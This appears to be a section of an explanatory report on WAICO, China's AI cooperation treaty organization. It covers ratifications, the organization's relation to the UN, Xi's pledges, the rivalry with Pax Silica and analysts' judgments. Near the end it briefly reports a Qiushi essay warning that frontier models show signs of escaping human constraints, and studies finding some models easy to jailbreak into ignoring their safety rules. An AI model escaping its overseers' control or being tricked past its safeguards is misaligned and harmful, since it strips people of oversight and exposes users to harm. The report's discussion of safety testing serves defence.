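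China moved first, when the Standing Committee of its legislature, the National People's Congress, voted on 6 November 2026 to ratify the Agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia followed twelve days later, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the Agreement, according to Kazakov's report for the state broadcaster Vesti, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification and often lets a government act without a parliamentary vote. In the decree, Mishustin also instructed Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

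Once formally lodged, the two consents would count toward the three that Article 15 requires. WAICO was not yet operating when China ratified. SESEC had found in August that WAICO's leadership and governance were still being settled, and on 9 November Guo described the organization as still being set up and promised to get it running.

Under Article 17, a member can leave by giving at least one year's written notice, but it must still meet any obligations it incurred as a member, including unpaid contributions. Joining is therefore a modest commitment for a government unsure about WAICO. It would have to pay a share of the budget and wait at least a year to leave.

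### Outside the UN

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter, as do many bodies with no legal tie to the UN. The General Assembly did not create WAICO, does not approve its budget and cannot give it instructions. Under Article 3, the organization is to promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework" and cooperate with other international organizations. The Agreement does not specify whether WAICO or the UN process has to adapt to the other.

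China has not withdrawn its 2023 support for discussing an AI institution within the UN framework. It submitted the Initiative to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in November 2025, four months after Li proposed WAICO (China, 2025). China may still want a UN institution and see WAICO as a complement, or it may have concluded that the UN would never agree on one. Washington's rejection of global AI governance would have made the second conclusion reasonable, and a treaty among willing states did not need American consent.

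WAICO could later become a UN specialized agency. The Universal Postal Union, whose payment classes WAICO borrows, began as an independent organization in 1874 and became a specialized agency in 1948. Such agencies keep their own members, budgets and governing bodies but have a formal agreement with the UN. The General Assembly would have to approve WAICO's agreement, and countries that have stayed out of WAICO could vote on it there.

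Magliveras expects WAICO to matter at the UN even without a formal link. The UN's work on AI has led to no binding rules or treaty negotiations, so if WAICO produced binding rules, the UN could hardly leave it out of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The argument is plausible for the Dialogue, where 38 states with a common position would be hard to ignore. It is weaker for the UN's scientific panel, which Magliveras imagines drafting a legal instrument based on WAICO's work. The panel's reports must be non-prescriptive, so the General Assembly would first have to change the panel's mandate.

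### Xi's pledges

The day after the signing, Xi opened WAIC and a high-level meeting on AI governance held alongside it, before representatives from more than 100 countries. He announced that WAICO had come into being and promised 5,000 training places over five years. Vision IAS's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) Launched* (2026), a summary from an Indian exam-preparation company, gives the same figure and presents the training as Chinese support for the new organization. Xi's other pledges included cooperation centres and a weather-warning system.

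The Agreement does not oblige China to keep these promises. The training pledge is still more concrete than the 200 capacity-building programmes that Ma promised in 2025, because it specifies how many people would be trained. If the 5,000 places over five years were shared equally among the 37 signatories other than China, each country would get about 27 a year, enough to train a regulator's technical staff but far too few to build an AI industry.

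The value of the places also depends on what they are for, since a week of lectures in Shanghai and a two-year engineering degree would each count as one place. When Guo spoke about WAICO in November, he promised practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, but in Cao and Sun's account he didn't say how many people had been trained or name any centre that had opened.

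## How governments and analysts have judged the organization

WAICO's supporters and critics have based their arguments on the Agreement, the list of signatories and China's conduct elsewhere. As of November 2026 the organization was not yet operating, so they had no decisions or finished projects to judge.

### Support for the UN or competition with it

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and spoke at WAIC the next day. He called the Initiative a strong message of Chinese leadership and WAICO "its natural development", according to the official text of his speech, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (United Nations, 2026). He clearly welcomed the organization but did not ask any country to join.

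Guterres then said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and that "the table has now been built" through the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quoted the first remark but left out the next sentence, about the UN dialogue.

China argues that WAICO and the UN do different jobs. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the Agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Quartz (2026) reported that a senior Chinese economic official was still promoting a UN-led framework in June. WAICO can also run training programmes, which the UN's two new AI bodies cannot. But in Shanghai Guterres asked for support for two UN capacity-building projects. One is a network of training and cooperation centres, and more than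 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for it. The other is a Global Fund for AI, and Guterres promised recommendations on it soon. WAICO could end up seeking the same money and teachers as these projects.

Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, argues that China uses the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. His comments appear in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments published by the Slovak research institute CEIAS. In his view, WAICO would not have to replace any UN body. It could train officials and set standards until China's approach became normal among its members, who would then promote that approach in more influential forums. Caster adds that China supports the UN selectively, preferring processes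 that governments control to the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society also take part. China's general statements of support for the UN therefore do not answer his criticism. He concedes that China's bid for leadership has so far been more aspiration than impact.

Basu expects China to build a preliminary consensus inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN, as the EU's members also do. This would make WAICO more a caucus within the UN system than a rival to it. Such a caucus would have limited influence in the General Assembly, where WAICO's 38 signatories are about a fifth of the members and China found more than 140 sponsors for its 2024 resolution without any such organization. A disciplined group of 38 would matter more in the Global Dialogue, whose co-chairs are to look for common understandings in 2027, because a few dozen governments could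 block them.

In *WAICO emerges* (2026), András Hárs, an international lawyer at Hungary's Ludovika University of Public Service, offers a reason why China did not simply work through the UN. Hárs observes that China seeks influence inside existing organizations where it can get it, as in the World Health Organization, and founds its own where Western governments will not give up their leading positions, as in development banking. In AI there was no organization to take over, and governments disagreed too much for the UN to create one soon. This explanation fits events since 2023 better than the idea that China never wanted a UN institution.

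The Trump administration dislikes global rules from either WAICO or the UN, so the United States has not objected to WAICO on the UN's behalf. A senior State Department official repeated this position in June but said the administration was discussing some "real-world harms" with allies, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The United States still sent a White House adviser to the Global Dialogue in July, and the adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

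At the same meeting, ten days before the signing in Shanghai, the EU gave a statement for all its members, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It called for AI governance grounded in international human rights law and described the participation of companies, experts and civil society as essential. The statement does not mention WAICO, but WAICO plainly falls short on participation because only governments sit on its Council. The EU had also asked the UN to build on existing work by bodies such as UNESCO and the Council of Europe, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*. Serbia, a candidate to join the EU, has signed the Agreement, which Caster calls a wake-up call for Europe.

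### Developing countries and Chinese influence

Governments want the capacity-building that WAICO promises. The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026).

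The unequal distribution of computing power helps explain this. The UN's scientific panel reported at the session that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries the remaining 10%. The ranking supports China's claim that it is responding to a real demand, but it does not show that governments want China in particular to meet that demand, or that their citizens share their priorities.

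In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions, though they used Chinese AI products and attended Chinese seminars. That claim is now out of date, because 28 governments besides China's signed the Agreement eight weeks later. Basu also expected these countries to deal with several powers and avoid adopting China's whole vision. This may well hold, because a signature shows only that a government sees some value in being a founding member and does not mind being seen with China on AI. It does not commit the government to ratify the treaty or follow WAICO's standards, let alone accept China's view of sovereignty.

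Kazakhstan has given the fullest explanation for joining. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI and that every state should be able to build its own digital infrastructure. Tokayev also said that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Kazakhstan depends heavily on oil exports and hopes to make AI an export industry, so it has economic reasons to seek technology wherever it can and to want a say in the rules.

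The motives of Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are harder to establish. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs to sign, which suggests it is more interested in investment and technology than in doctrine. Brazil and Kenya, another signatory, had taken part in the G7's discussions in France as partner countries only a month earlier, so neither appears to have chosen a side.

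Hárs suggests that Kenya and Ethiopia signed because they owed China so much for infrastructure that they "had little choice". Debt may have played a part, but it is a poor explanation of which countries signed. Angola has borrowed more from China than any other African country and is not among the 37 signatories whose names are known.

India, the most populous developing country and a member with China of the BRICS group of emerging economies, did not join the organization and has not accepted China's claim to have built it for the Global South. Its exact reasons are uncertain. Hárs points to the membership of Pakistan, which used Chinese weapons in its last armed conflict with India, and to India's interest in the EU's model of regulation. The first reason is more convincing, because Brazil signed even though its lawmakers have also borrowed from the EU. India had also moved closer to Washington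 by then. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, during its own AI summit.

A week after the signing, Brookings convened a group of specialists and published their remarks without names. Speakers called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said that it had few African participants and that its signatories were concentrated among large emerging economies. The signatory list supports only some of this. Ten of the first 29 signatories were African, and only Asia had more. Those ten were 19% of Africa's 54 countries, while the 29 were 15% of all UN members. The list also included Lesotho, Laos and Kyrgyzstan, which are neither large nor, in most senses, emerging powers. The speakers were right that no Western country had signed and that most African governments had not. Their remark about commitments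 is also fair, since Xi's pledges are not part of the Agreement.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, argues that WAICO mostly brings together the AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that analysts are mistaken to treat it mainly as a rule-making body. Norms and standards might then spread more through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents. Chinese open-weight models are cheap and have permissive licences, so governments and companies adopt them for practical reasons. A ministry that built its services on such a model might later find it convenient to use Chinese safety tests and technical standards as well, without having voted for them.

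Download figures strongly support the first step in this argument. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Downloads are a rough measure because one developer's automated system can download the same model many times, but the gap is too large for repeat downloads to explain all of it. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) also warns that cheap open-weight models could entrench Chinese standards and raise costs for American companies abroad.

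It is less certain that people who use a model will absorb its maker's norms. Basu gives the example of a Chinese model that censors material on the right to protest wherever in the world people use it. That could happen, but users can retrain an open-weight model much more easily than a closed one that they reach over the internet. Kazakhstan's two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights from the American company Meta, and few people would say that Kazakhstan has adopted American norms as a result. Much probably depends on whether a country has engineers who can test and alter the models they download. If WAICO trained such engineers, it would weaken Chinese influence through models, at least of the kind Basu describes.

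### How much power Beijing would have

China proposed WAICO, hosts it in Shanghai and is the only member with companies near the frontier of AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls the organization a route for pushing the Global South onto China's "AI stack" of chips, models and software. Her comment appears in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina project. She thinks China's offer is more attractive than its earlier attempts at technology organizations, but wants a broader range of countries to join before she calls it a success.

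The organization's formal rules limit China's power. Any state can apply to join, a member can leave with a year's notice, and China has no veto in the Council. China has more formal power at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where votes depend largely on capital and its share of about a quarter of the votes is enough to block the most important decisions.

China's advantages in WAICO are mostly informal. As host, it decides who gets a visa and is well placed to supply staff. It could also shape the agenda by choosing which projects to fund. China's promises of equality are unlikely to extend to Taiwan, which is building its own language model to rely less on Chinese data and models. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this effort, despite its calls for respect for other cultures.

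Members' ties to other powers are a stronger check than the voting rule, and Pax Silica is the most important test of whether members can keep those ties. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other things AI depends on. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June 2026 and presented it as a way to strengthen supply chains and coordination among "trusted allies and partners". Kazakhstan joined at the summit where the EU signed.

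| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | China proposed it in July 2025 | The United States launched it in December 2025 |
| Legal form | Treaty | Non-binding declaration |
| Signatories | 38 | 25, including the EU |
| Main subjects | Capacity-building, shared rules and standards | Supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals |
| Resources announced | 5,000 Chinese training places over five years | Three US-funded projects, at $1 million to $50 million |

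Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, report that George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group described WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. Li Qiang proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica existed, which suggests that it did not begin as a response, but the description may still fit how the two groups now compete. Pax Silica has attracted similar criticism. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports complaints that it is unfocused and centred on the United States, and several of the Brookings participants asked what it had to offer.

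Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both. It runs its two national supercomputers on Nvidia chips, and the first was late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026) reports that the country has also bought OpenAI licences for teachers and launched a national language model with the Chinese company 01.AI. On this evidence, WAICO membership has not made Kazakhstan dependent on China alone, and if anything the United States has more leverage over the country through chip exports.

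In August Reuters reported that US officials wanted to end such arrangements and had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of a separate American statement on AI, a group that includes Pax Silica's members. The draft says that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones, according to the Reuters story in TechCentral. It does not name China or WAICO, but an unnamed US official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". The State Department would not comment, and China's embassy in Washington objected to politicizing technology. The letter was still unsent on 9 November, according to Alekeyev, and Kazakhstan was working with both sides.

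The draft gives some support to China's complaint about exclusive groups, since the only known demand that countries choose sides has come from Washington. It also shows how WAICO could become more dependent on China. If the United States forced countries to choose, members with American ties might leave, and those that remained would have fewer alternatives to Chinese technology.

Neither the United States nor China is an entirely reliable supplier of AI models. Tanner and colleagues recount that several Pax Silica members wanted assurances about access to American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Blablová thinks that such episodes make China look like the steadier partner. But Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. China could not take back open weights that people had already downloaded,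 but it could withhold the next generation of models, and nothing known about the Agreement would entitle WAICO's members to it.

### The dangers of advanced AI

Blablová observes that WAICO treats safety and governance largely as a matter of distributing AI capabilities to states that lack them. The argument for this approach is that a country without engineers or computing power cannot test a model or respond when one fails. This argument is strong for everyday harms such as a faulty medical tool. It is much weaker for the risk that a highly capable model escapes its developers' control, because those developers are nearly all in the United States and China, and WAICO cannot inspect developers in either country.

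Chinese leaders have begun to speak more directly about the possibility of losing control of AI. Xi referred to "loss of control" in his speech at WAIC in July. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in the DigiChina forum that this was his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. An essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggested a broader worry about preserving human judgment and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, sees a modest but real change. She argues that Chinese officials treated the dangers of advanced models as distant while Chinese models lagged, and have become more attentive as those models approach the frontier.

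By November the language was much stronger. Qiushi, the party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay does not set policy or give WAICO new powers, but it makes it harder to argue that the Chinese leadership regards such risks as a purely Western concern.

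China has taken up these risks directly with the United States. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Шанхайская симфония* (2026) described consultations planned for September on the risks of the most advanced models, separately from its account of WAICO. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that Washington announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September.

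Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

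These talks have produced little that anyone could verify, but they involve the two governments with the most power over frontier AI and cover military uses, which the Agreement excludes. The other 191 UN members have no seat, though a serious accident with an advanced model could affect any of them. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre, raised the prospect of American cooperation with China under WAICO itself, but Washington's draft letter makes that unlikely for now.

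WAICO could do more about the safety of the models its members already use. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier than comparable Western ones to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules. She suggests that WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging stricter tests of Chinese and other models. At a UN telecommunications summit in July, a Chinese government research institute already invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. WAICO's members would have a strong interest in such tests because they are among the most likely users of the models, but China would have to accept the publication of unflattering results about its own companies.
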